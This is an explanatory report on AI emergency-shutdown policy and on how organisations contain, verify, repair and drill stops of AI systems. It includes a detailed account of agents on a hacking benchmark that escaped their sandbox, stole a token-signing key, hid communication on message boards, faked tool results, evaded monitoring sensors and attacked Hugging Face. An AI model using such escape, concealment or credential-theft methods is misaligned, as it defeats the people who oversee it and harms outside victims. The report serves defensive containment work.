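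In the House of Lords in September, Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency shutdown power. The government said on 11 September, before Parliament had voted, that it opposed the proposal. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government's argument that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. The government also said that companies are responsible for developing their products safely, and that it would continue to study the risks through its AI Security Institute. It did not rule out further proportionate measures.

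Earlier, in February, a minister had asked an MP to withdraw other amendments on AI because the bill was "technology-agnostic", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The minister argued that naming AI in the reporting rules would give one source of risk undue priority.

On 12 October the government promised to consider how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents and how organisations might report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI incidents, and in late November MPs were debating the bill with a new AI clause. Miller's opinion article *Cyber security* explains that the clause lets the government gather information when "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. This power may help investigators afterwards, but it does not give anyone a way to stop the agent.

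Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Miller, who works at HelmGuard, considers the trigger too narrow because a company that never had oversight cannot lose it. HelmGuard's monitoring caught an agent trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, and its defences blocked the attempt. Because no incident followed, any report by HelmGuard would be voluntary.

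Miller's objection matters most for companies with undocumented paths. If nobody knew that the analyst's nightly job was scoring customers, a lawyer could dispute whether the company ever had oversight to lose. When MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

### Official advice

The official advice on agents is voluntary, but it is closer to a deployer's daily work than the bills are. The joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, is for organisations that build, supply or run agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, mainly for organisations building environments where agents will have a lot of autonomy. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC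 Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

| | Joint guidance, May 2026 | NCSC interim advice, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to stop | Interrupt a task while it runs; return to a version that worked | Halt an agent, cut its network access and cut its link to the model |
| Speed | No time limit | "Immediately" |
| Evidence | Tested incident procedures; logs that agents cannot alter | Protected logs of the agent and its environment |
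| Older systems | No separate rules | Mainly about environments that organisations are building |

The joint guidance recommends that agents stop and ask a person by default when they are uncertain, and that rules automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A retailer whose agent pays refunds has arguably gone beyond that limit, and an insurer whose model decides claims almost certainly has.

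Its most useful recommendation for an old company is probably a trusted registry of agents. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are actually running, and systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on it. This blocks unlisted paths even if nobody ever finds them. But when the rule takes effect, every forgotten program that does useful work would fail at once. Staff can reduce the damage by spending several weeks logging the requests the rule would refuse before enforcing it. The registry would also miss the analyst's nightly job, since it logs in with her account and looks like a person.

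Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* gives the fullest account of the British advice. The NCSC wants named people to be responsible for each agent's activity and recommends giving every agent its own identity. It suggests that organisations initially run experiments during office hours, when more staff can watch them, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. A small company could adopt this advice immediately and at little cost.

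The NCSC also describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a model on the organisation's own machines. The strictest level makes an escape harder, but it also prevents a supplier from withdrawing the model in an emergency.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, covers systems that are not agents, such as old scoring models, as well as new agents. It recommends that organisations have ways to disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. Organisations decide how fast deactivation should be and how to demonstrate it.

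### The case for a statutory stop power

Supporters of a government stop power want the state to be able to shut down an AI system when its developer cannot or will not. Clement-Jones told the BBC that such a power would be a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He argued that the British government lacks a clear legal power to direct an emergency shutdown. A developer may have commercial reasons to delay a shutdown, especially if the harm falls on people who are not its customers.

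A statute can also limit a power that a government already uses. In June the US government caused two models to be withdrawn without explaining its concern in detail. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would have to identify a covered incident, act proportionately and report to Congress, and the developer could go to court. Customers might still have lost the models, but they would have had a better idea of what could trigger an order.

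Darren Guccione of Keeper Security makes a more practical argument in ITPro. He expects a legal requirement to set an emergency baseline for frontier developers and to replace vendors' assurances with controls that customers can verify. The second benefit depends on how the law is written. Under the American bill, the government would verify a shutdown and keep the non-public information it received confidential, so a customer might learn only that the developer had not broken the law.

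### The case against

The British government's main argument is that one country's shutdown switch cannot reach models elsewhere. Closing a data centre in Britain, for example, may not affect an agent running in another country. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees that a national switch would not be workable without cooperation from providers and across the whole infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

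This objection counts strongly against relying on a national switch, but less against having one. If a harmful agent were running in a British data centre, a power to shut down the centre could protect the hospitals the agent was attacking, even if copies survived elsewhere. The government would still have to show that the shutdown would do less damage than the agent, since hospitals may depend on the same data centre.

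Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes in ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks as well as in data centres, so somebody would have to find all of it before shutting it down. But a government would rarely need to stop all AI. It would more often need to stop one model or one group of agents, which is easier if they run on a few companies' servers.

TechRadar's article argues that no emergency power would have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's tests. This is probably right, because nobody noticed the incidents for months, and a minister cannot order a stop to something nobody has detected. The article prefers a narrower stop, which a company can prepare whether or not a government has a stop power. The two conflict only if lawmakers or managers treat a switch as a reason to neglect other safeguards.

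On balance, the case for a narrow power over the largest developers seems stronger than the case for a power to close data centres. A developer can usually withdraw a hosted model without turning off unrelated services, as Anthropic did in June, and the law can name in advance who must act.

### What an order would leave running

Neither side of the debate offers much help to a deployer that does not know all the paths by which its systems call models and act on their output. Suppose the US government orders the retailer's supplier to shut down a model. The supplier does so within minutes and truthfully confirms it, but the retailer still pays the refunds in its queue, and a forgotten program switches to another supplier's model and approves more refunds.

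The supplier must notify its users as far as practicable, but it can notify only the contacts it has. For the shoe shop the retailer bought, that contact is an administrator who left after the sale. The government's audit would miss this because it checks whether the supplier obeyed the order.

A deployer that has to suspend a system itself may switch off the main service and tell a regulator in good faith that it has stopped using the system, while a nightly job still runs it. Before telling the regulator this, the company should check that the harmful action has stopped, for example by looking for new payments at the payment service. It should also say which paths it has checked and how, because a regulator can act more safely on a list with known gaps than on an assurance that turns out to be wrong.

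The company can record most of what it needs for this in the inventory. For each path, the owner can add the legal duties that apply, the authority or supplier to notify, and the date of the last significant change. Lawyers can fill in the duties in advance, but only engineers will know about the change, so each entry needs input from both.

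## Carrying out a containment and restoring service

Once somebody orders a stop, staff need to follow the right sequence, because a mistake can let the harm continue or destroy records they will need later. There is no standard procedure for AI systems yet. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of more than 20 leaders and experts ranked incident-response playbooks third among the most cost-effective AI security projects still to be done. The panel was small, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. For now, an organisation can adapt the sequence that security teams use against ordinary intruders.

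### The order of work

| Step | Choice | What usually decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit harm | Block the harmful action now, or find the cause first | The time limit agreed for that kind of alarm |
| 2. Preserve evidence | Copy records before the block, or after it | Whether the harm would continue during the copying |
| 3. Cut paths | Close each path as staff find it, or all of them together | Whether the system can switch to another path |
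| 4. Replace credentials | Replace those known to be misused, or all that the system could read | How complete the access records are |
| 5. Look for copies and leftovers | Search the affected service, or everywhere the system could write | What the system's credentials allowed |
| 6. Verify from outside | Trust the stop control's own report, or check where actions take effect | Whether the system could have altered the report |
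| 7. Repair effects | Reverse an action, compensate for it or let it stand | What each choice costs the people affected |
| 8. Restore in stages | Bring back the old design, or a changed one | Whether staff know why the old one failed |

The first step can be crude. The retailer might block every refund the software requests, including correct ones, to give staff time to close the separate paths properly.

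Several people can work at once, but one person should give the orders. Another should write down each action and its time, because staff will later need to tell their own changes from the agent's.

Staff should cut the agent's access paths before they replace the credentials. If they replace a key while the agent can still read the company's key store, the agent can get the new key too. Revoking credentials alone can also be slow, because a token already in use may keep working until it expires.

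### OpenAI's two attempts in July 2026

OpenAI had to contain its agents twice in one month. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in environments that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from each other. But they could all reach a shared internal service that stored software packages. They got past the isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service and by using credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI describes only one function of the service as legacy, so the case is mainly evidence about shared services, leftovers and incomplete inventories.

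Most of the account comes from OpenAI's own technical report. The company hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings. Staff of the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. However, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their review did not cover OpenAI's response.

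The shared service failed late on 4 July under the agents' traffic. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes, and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident opened. Agents had outside access again at 00:06 on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not begin its second response until another alert on 19 July.

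| Date in July | What OpenAI did | What this missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | How much the agents relied on each other's messages |
| 6 | Brought back a rebuilt service with the known flaw closed | Other flaws in the same service |
| 7 | Resumed its hacking tests | Habits that a model had learned in training |
| 19 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs | Other work that used the same family of models |
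| 20, first hours | Ended 6 workloads created by agents, disabled 311 repositories they used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts | Credentials and files that agents had placed outside OpenAI |
| 23 | Had reports that all work using the model family had stopped, and locked the models away | A little-used copy |
| 25 | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | The same copy |
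| 29 | Found the copy and shut it down | Nothing that OpenAI has reported |

### Limiting harm before finding the cause

The second alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine that ran the shared service and created another administrator account. Much of the damage OpenAI had to repair inside its own systems therefore happened after the alert.

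OpenAI does not explain the delay. It says the alert concerned unusual activity by the shared service's accounts, and that nothing at the time linked this activity to the attack on Hugging Face. Responders could still have limited the harm by disconnecting the service before they knew which test was responsible, though this would have interrupted other research.

Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI described in August, staff would have had to decide by about 12:33 if they had been working on the case from the start and the alert had counted as severe. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on the day it began its review, although its incidents were months old by then.

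At most companies, the first block belongs where the harmful action takes effect, such as the payment service, because a block there also stops actions that arrive by paths nobody has found yet.

### Preserving evidence

Ending a program destroys whatever it holds in memory, so if possible, staff should disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and disks, and then shut it down. Staff should not delay disconnecting the machine to make the copies. At the payments company in the earlier example, where a real fault costs £50,000 a minute, a ten-minute delay could cost £500,000.

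For an AI-enabled system, the useful records include the prompts and settings in use, the model version, the tool call log, the agent's saved notes and the contents of every queue. A supplier may hold some of these records and delete them on a schedule, so somebody should ask the supplier within the first hour to keep them.

OpenAI made its most important discovery from evidence it preserved on 20 July. Agents had been storing files in an account at another organisation, and the files OpenAI saved from there included Hugging Face credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected.

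Preserved evidence is of little use if nobody reads it before the restart. OpenAI kept the service's storage on 5 July, but its leaders overlooked the agents' message board, which responders had noticed on 27 June and another team had noticed in late May. A search for earlier alerts about the same service might have connected these observations, but rebuilding the service within hours left little time for one.

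Records can also be wrong if the agents had access to them. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts they reviewed. All the cases they found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with this finding. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the service. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. It is safer to send logs continuously to a separate account where the agents' credentials don't work.

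Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models blocked the company from analysing its attack logs because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company instead ran a model with published weights on its own machines, and says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, on the company's systems.

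A company should choose and test such a model beforehand, particularly since its usual model may be the one it has just stopped. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to help analyse the transcripts. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Cutting paths and replacing credentials

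The rebuild of 6 July closed the flaw that the agents had used to become administrators and removed a shared credential from new tests. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. The failures were encouraging, but they showed only that those requests no longer worked, and the agents later exploited other flaws in the same service. Willison (2026) reports in a separate post that the release notes for an update to the service's software list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

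Once agents have taken over a component, responders should assume that it has more flaws than the one they found. They can repair it again or remove it. After the second alert, OpenAI blocked its research environment from using the service, then removed the service from that environment completely. Removal is disruptive because agents also need software packages for legitimate work. OpenAI might have been able to resume the tests on 7 July by copying in a fixed set of packages beforehand, but any task that needed another package would have failed.

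If agents share what they learn, staff should close the paths at the same time. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, so when one found a path, many others could soon use it. Breaking the link between agents may not be enough, although Gruetzemacher suggests otherwise for accidental loss of control. After the rebuild ended the agents' first message board, they built another in the same service within three days.

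The safe assumption is that an agent has copied every credential it could read. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew were affected and then began replacing others as a precaution. But replacing a credential can break a forgotten program that depends on it, so an old company may need weeks to replace them all.

Staff should first disable any credential that can create others. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the shared service used to sign its access tokens. Anyone with that key could make new administrator tokens, so deleting 22 administrator accounts would have achieved little while the key still worked. Some of the tokens the agents obtained were valid for a year, so staff could not wait for them to expire.

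### Looking for copies and leftovers

Agents left the stolen key, along with code for using it, in a part of the service that other agents could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key and regained administrator access. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the later ones needed only the files.

The agents also left behind internet connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems. They had replaced a trusted file in the shared service with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the file, but restarting a test machine could have run it automatically. Staff should therefore check stored files before restarting anything that loads them.

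It also took OpenAI several days to find every copy of the models. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the model family had stopped. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, which suggests the earlier reports were incomplete or covered less than they seemed to. The copy found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a version saved during training, and had little traffic. OpenAI does not say whether it had done any harm.

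Staff who search traffic records will find the busiest copies first. They need a list of saved model files, showing which model each came from, to find copies with little or no traffic. Most companies have no checkpoints, but they may have an earlier model in reserve, a suspended agent session or a prompt that another team copied into its own agent.

Some effects of a fault can remain in the model itself. The agents that built the new message board on 8 July ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board and its internet access existed. OpenAI found that the model's training had rewarded unofficial communication of this kind, so deleting the old messages did not remove the behavior. A company that trains a model on its own records has a similar problem if those records include the faulty system's decisions. It needs to exclude those decisions from the training data or return to a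 model trained before the fault began.

To make the search manageable, staff can start from the agent's credentials and the time of the first harmful action. They then list everything those credentials created or changed since:

- accounts, keys and permissions;
- scheduled jobs and programs waiting for a signal;
- files, prompts and saved notes that other agents read;
- network connections and sharing links;
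- files and accounts at other organisations.

If several programs share a key, the list will include a lot of legitimate work that staff will have to sort through. They should then run the same search on any new credentials they find, or they will miss whatever the agent did under an account it created.

### Verifying from outside

A console that shows an agent as stopped may only have sent the stop command. Whoever verifies the stop should check records that the agent could not have altered, such as the payment service's ledger, the network provider's logs or the supplier's invoice. OpenAI's monitoring tool would have been a weak source by the afternoon of 19 July, because agents had obtained its sensors' credentials.

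The best outside check in this case came from the victim, Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face matched logs from its own platform with logs from an outside environment that the agents had used. It says it cut off the agents that day, and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed support this. It is therefore fairly certain that the agents had lost access to Hugging Face, but they still had access inside OpenAI for almost another week.

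A fall in activity is weaker evidence, because it can have other causes. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped early on 12 July, and the reviewers do not know why. If Hugging Face had assumed from the drop in traffic that its defences were working, it would have been wrong, because other agents copied its source code the next day.

Staff also need to decide how long to watch for further actions. If a missed path acts at random times, the chance of seeing nothing from it is

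chance of seeing nothing = e^(−t/m)

where t is how long staff watch, m is the average time between actions and e is about 2.718. Suppose the retailer watches the payment service for 24 hours. If a missed path pays a refund every 8 hours on average, the chance of seeing nothing is about 5%. If it pays one every three days, the chance is 72%, so a quiet day says very little. To have a 95% chance of catching a path, staff need to watch for about three times the average gap between its actions. The formula does not apply to scheduled jobs, and for these staff should check the schedule and watch at least until the next run.

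Staff can save time by testing the controls directly. From each place where the agent ran, they can request a one-cent refund to the company's own account and confirm that the payment service refuses it. They should also check that an employee can still pay a genuine refund, because a fault that blocks all refunds would also make the first test pass.

### Repairing what the system did

To begin the repair, staff should list the affected actions, using the system where those actions took effect as the source. The list should cover a period starting well before the first complaint, because the fault may have started earlier. Staff can then divide the actions into complete, half finished and still waiting.

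#### Completed actions

Staff can reverse some completed actions, such as a change to a customer's address, if the system kept the old value. Others need a compensating action, a new one that offsets the original, such as paying a claim that the model wrongly refused. The original entry should stay in the records so that an auditor can see both actions.

Some effects cannot be undone. OpenAI's agents downloaded private data and source code from Hugging Face, and nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. Hugging Face could still replace the stolen credentials, check that its published software was clean, and advise its users to replace their own access tokens and look for unusual activity.

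Reversing an action can also recover too little to justify the work. In the first example, the retailer paid 260 wrong refunds of 50 dollars each. Suppose contacting each customer takes an employee 20 minutes, at a cost of 10 dollars per customer, and 30% of customers return the money. The retailer would recover an average of 15 dollars per refund, or 5 dollars after labor costs. That is a total gain of 1,300 dollars for about 87 hours of work and 260 awkward conversations. It would do better to let these refunds stand and pursue only the large ones.

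Customers whom the system wrongly turned down should come first, because they may be short of money and may not know that they can complain. Staff have to review the refusals and contact these customers themselves rather than wait for them to call.

#### Half-finished work

Stopping an agent can interrupt a task between two steps. Suppose a refund agent asks the payment service to pay a customer, then marks the order as refunded. If staff stop the agent between these steps, the customer has the money but the order is still not marked as refunded, so the agent may pay again when it restarts.

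Reconciliation means comparing the two records and correcting the differences:

| Payment service | Order record | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Refunded | Check only whether the refund was right |
| Paid | Open | Mark the order as refunded before any restart |
| Not paid | Refunded | Pay the customer if the refund was due; otherwise correct the record |
| Pending | Either | Cancel the payment or wait for the result, then check again |

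Staff have to compare individual orders, because totals can hide errors. Suppose the payment service lists 1,200 refunds and the order records show 1,185. The totals differ by 15, but 35 orders could need attention if 25 refunds were paid but not marked in the order records and 10 were marked but not paid.

A unique reference for each refund can prevent double payment. If the software sends the same reference again, the payment service does not pay a second time. Many old systems lack this feature or create a new reference at every attempt. Staff working with those systems should finish the reconciliation before they restart anything that can make payments.

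Staff also need to correct any copies of the wrong refund records. Finance reports, fraud scores and other models may have used these records, and the inventory should show where the records were sent. If staff correct only the originals, a nightly job may later copy the old errors back.

### Conditions for a restart

OpenAI's second restart was more cautious than its first. The company decides separately for each type of work whether a model may run again, and requires a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even the lower-risk hacking tests. This makes sense after an incident with several causes, because one type of work may be safe while another still depends on the part that failed.

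For an ordinary company, reasonable conditions are:

- Staff know how the harmful actions happened and have blocked them in at least two places.
- The outside check has found no harmful actions for the agreed period.
- Reconciliation is complete for every action that the system could repeat.
- Staff have tried the stop control on the version that is about to start.
- A fallback is ready in case they have to stop the system again.

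The company may never find the exact cause, particularly if the fault was in a supplier's model, but it can still restart the system with fewer permissions. The conditions for restarting should not be so strict that the fallback does more harm than the AI would. For example, waiting for certainty hurts customers if tired employees are making more mistakes than the repaired system is likely to make.

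A restart can begin with the system making decisions that have no effect, which staff compare with employees' decisions. The system can then handle a small share of real cases. If 1% of its decisions are still harmful, 300 cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful decision. A retailer that handles 100 refunds an hour and gives the agent 5% of them will need 60 hours to reach 300. Giving it 20% would take 15 hours but expose four times as many customers each hour. Someone also has to check all 300 decisions, since a wrong refund may look correct.

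### Overload after a restart

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is a good example of how a recovery can cause its own problems, although no AI failure was involved. The fault was in Service Control, the software that checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies and limits. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that it had added a feature in May without a feature flag or proper error handling, and that the faulty code had not run during the rollout. A policy change with blank fields then triggered the code and crashed Service Control around the world.

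The status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's report. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the faulty part everywhere within 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In larger regions, such as us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database.

Google slowed the restart and sent some traffic elsewhere, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives a preliminary duration of three hours for the whole incident, but ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m. Pacific time, more than seven hours after the start.

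ITPro quotes Google admitting that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff. With this method, a program that gets no answer waits before it tries again, doubles the wait after each failure and adds a random amount, so that programs do not all retry together. If 1,000 programs restart together but spread their first calls to a database at random over five minutes, the database receives about 3 requests a second instead of 1,000 in the same second. When old software cannot spread out its calls, staff can restart a few copies at a time or limit requests at a proxy.

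A backlog may also build up while an AI-enabled system is off. Suppose the insurer's main service, which normally decides 1,800 claims an hour, is off for six hours and employees handle only a few urgent cases. About 10,800 claims are waiting when it returns. If the service can decide at most 2,400 claims an hour, it can handle 600 old claims an hour in addition to the new ones, so clearing the backlog takes about 18 hours. Employees can shorten this by removing duplicates first, since customers who got no answer may have sent the same claim twice.

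The insurer's limit on payments per hour should stay on while the service catches up. If staff release the backlog too fast, the extra payments will trigger the limit, as a fault would, and the service will be restricted again. Staff will then be tempted to switch the limit off before anyone knows whether the repair has worked. They should instead release the old claims slowly enough to stay below the limit, starting with the most urgent.

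## Testing a stop and measuring readiness

A stop that worked in one incident may fail in the next because programs, permissions and staff change in between. An organisation can check whether its stop still works by running a drill, a planned exercise in which staff carry out a real stop and measure it. The system is working properly during a drill, so any path that staff fail to shut off just continues its normal work. The danger comes from the stop itself, which can interrupt service to customers or leave a change half made. Staff can reduce this danger by starting with less disruptive tests.

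### From a discussion to a drill across paths

In a discussion exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. At the insurer, the organiser might say that it is 11 p.m. on a Saturday and the claims model is approving claims it should refuse. The person on call decides which path to close first and finds its control in the inventory. The organiser adds a difficulty, such as a supplier that doesn't answer its emergency number. In two hours the group may discover that two managers each expect the other to approve a restart, or that nobody on the night shift can log in to the stop console. But the group won't learn whether the console works, and people tend to be optimistic about steps they have never tried.

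Suppliers should also take part, though this seems rare. In Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders, 89% had never practised incident response with partners.

A test on a copy of the system lets staff do things they wouldn't risk in production, such as cutting an agent off halfway through deleting a record. They can also try to provoke the agent into carrying on after it is told to stop. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how testers at Scale AI pose as trolls and hackers to make clients' agents misbehave before launch. In one project for a professional services firm, the agents broke their rules 68% of the time. Staff could adapt this method by giving an agent an urgent task, ordering it to stop just before it finishes, and watching whether it tries another route. They first have to confirm that the copy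 cannot reach any real system, since the machines in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests turned out to be online.

A test copy of an old system rarely matches it. Staff usually build the copy from installation scripts and current documents, so it lacks anything those omit, such as ten years of manual changes to a server. Exceptions often belong to a particular production account, person or network address, and a copy with new accounts won't have them. Staff also switch off the copy's scheduled jobs so that it doesn't email customers. Its queues are empty, and no other team reads its output. An acquired company or a supplier may have no copy at all.

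Most of these differences make the copy easier to stop than the original. If the insurer copied only its main service, the test would miss the portal, the payment queue and the nightly batch, which account for nearly all of its residual actions.

A drill on one production path includes the old servers and real exceptions on that path. The insurer might run it like this:

1. Choose an hour when enough employees are available to take over the work.
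2. Agree when to call the drill off, for example if more than 100 claims are waiting.
3. Send a few marked claims down the path, payable to the insurer's own account.
4. Have the person on call order the stop, without help from whoever built the control.
5. Watch the place where the actions take effect, and record the last one.
6. Restore the service and reconcile the records.

An announced drill reveals little about how well staff detect a problem or decide what to do, because they know when to expect it. To measure those abilities, the organiser can put an obvious error in the marked claims without warning the person on call. A second person should know the plan and be able to end the drill. The insurer should try announced drills first, to check that staff can restart the service before it runs a surprise drill.

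A drill across paths stops all of them at once. It can show whether one person has time to close four paths, and whether a program switches to another path when its first one closes. It is also the most disruptive test, and the stop control itself may cause an outage, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. The insurer should run it only after each path has passed its own drill. If a stop could endanger someone, staff need a replacement service running before they begin.

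Agents that work together need to be stopped together in at least one test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has lost its access to systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It also recommends giving agents no access until the organisation is sure they will stop, though read strictly, no number of drills can meet that condition.

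Suppose the insurer has one agent that reads claims, another that checks them for fraud and a third that pays them. Staff first stop the paying agent and watch whether the other two take over its task or start a replacement. They then stop all three, try each agent's credentials from every place it ran, and look for saved tasks that could resume later. The number of combinations of agents to stop grows from seven with three agents to 1,023 with ten, so a company with many agents has to choose which combinations to test. Agents that share a credential, a queue or stored notes are probably the most important to test together.

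A shutdown drill may involve agents that belong to other organisations. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), 97% of the technology leaders surveyed said they ran agents that call other agents, and 40% connected to other organisations' agents. Only 27% had defined who was accountable across the whole chain, so the others might not know whom to ask for permission to run a drill.

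### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what a manager needs to know:

- **Time to containment** starts, in a drill, with the first marked claim, which stands in for the first harmful action.
- **Share of known paths stopped** is the number of paths that staff closed within the agreed time, divided by the number in the inventory.
- **Residual actions** are easiest to count at the payment service, or wherever else they take effect.
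- **False reports of success** are the cases in which a person or a console reports a path as stopped while it is still acting.
- **Time to restore** runs from the order to stop until the system is working normally and has cleared its backlog.

Suppose the insurer runs a drill across its four paths. The organiser sends the first marked claim at 3:20 p.m., and the person on call orders the stop at 4 p.m.

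| Path | Console shows it as stopped | Last action | Residual actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main service | 4:01 p.m. | 4:01 p.m. | 30 |
| Acquired company's portal | 4:10 p.m. | 4:18 p.m. | 90 |
| Payment queue | 4:05 p.m. | 4:05 p.m. | 150 |
| Nightly batch | 4:10 p.m. | 3:00 a.m. | 6,000 |

If the agreed time was 20 minutes, staff stopped three of the four paths (75%) in time. But the path they missed produced 6,000 of the 6,270 residual actions, about 96%. The slowest path determines the time to containment, which was 11 hours and 40 minutes, and an average across the four paths would understate it.

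Two of the console's four reports were false at the time. The portal report was false for only eight minutes, but the batch report would have led everyone to go home before that path was closed. A false report is usually worse than a slow stop, because staff will keep trying to close a path if they know it is still open.

A team can improve its share of known paths by leaving difficult ones out of the inventory, so somebody outside the team should keep the inventory. Time to restore also matters, because people will hesitate to order a stop if the last one took two days to undo.

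### How little a few successes prove

If a stop fails with probability q each time, the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with n successes, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for q:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A control that fails one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20. The true rate may be much lower, but the drills alone can't show that.

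| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company that runs one drill a quarter would need almost 15 years to complete 59. Weekly drills would shorten that to just over a year, but a weekly schedule is realistic only for a small, largely automatic test. One failure in 20 drills raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 22%.

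The drills also have to be comparable: they must test the same control under similar conditions, and one result must not influence the next. If the insurer's 20 drills were five on each of its four paths, the bound for each path is 45%. If all 20 took place on weekday afternoons with the same experienced engineer, they are weak evidence of how a trainee would perform at 3 a.m. If the company replaced its login system after the fifteenth drill, only the last five tested the current system.

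Even if each control in a stop is reliable, the chance that at least one fails can be high. If each of four controls independently fails 5% of the time, all four will work in only about 81% of stops.

Someone who understands the control may reasonably trust it more than they would from the formula alone. For example, engineers don't need 299 drills before relying on a network block they can inspect line by line. But Knight's staff also thought they understood their router, and the formula is a useful check on such confidence. Drills are mainly for finding faults, and even the first drill can reveal one.

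Staff choose which paths to test from the inventory, so successful drills don't show whether they can stop unknown ones. The insurer could close its four listed paths in 20 straight drills while a fifth kept paying claims. Staff who watch the payment service during a drill may notice the fifth path, but only if it makes a payment during that time. A planned interruption or another search is a better way to look for it. A readiness report should also give the estimated number of missing paths beside the share stopped. In the earlier example, two searches found 92 of an estimated 100 callers, so even a perfect drill would have covered only about 92%.

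### When to test again

Changes to the system should trigger new tests, with a yearly drill for paths that seem not to have changed.

| What changed | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| An agent gained a tool or permission | A drill on the path that uses it |
| The supplier updated the model | A test on a copy in which staff try to provoke the agent, then a drill on its riskiest path |
| Somebody approved an exception | A drill on the exempt path |
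| The company replaced its gateway, login system or stop console | A drill across paths |
| The company bought another company or changed supplier | A discussion exercise with the new administrators, then a drill on each new path |
| New people joined the on-call rota or the fallback team | A discussion exercise, then a drill that they run themselves |
| A stop failed, in a drill or an incident | The same test, after the repair |

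A company that changes its agents every day cannot run a production drill for every change. It can group small changes and test them weekly, but an agent shouldn't be able to make payments through a new tool until the company has shown that it can cut off the tool.

### What the surveys report

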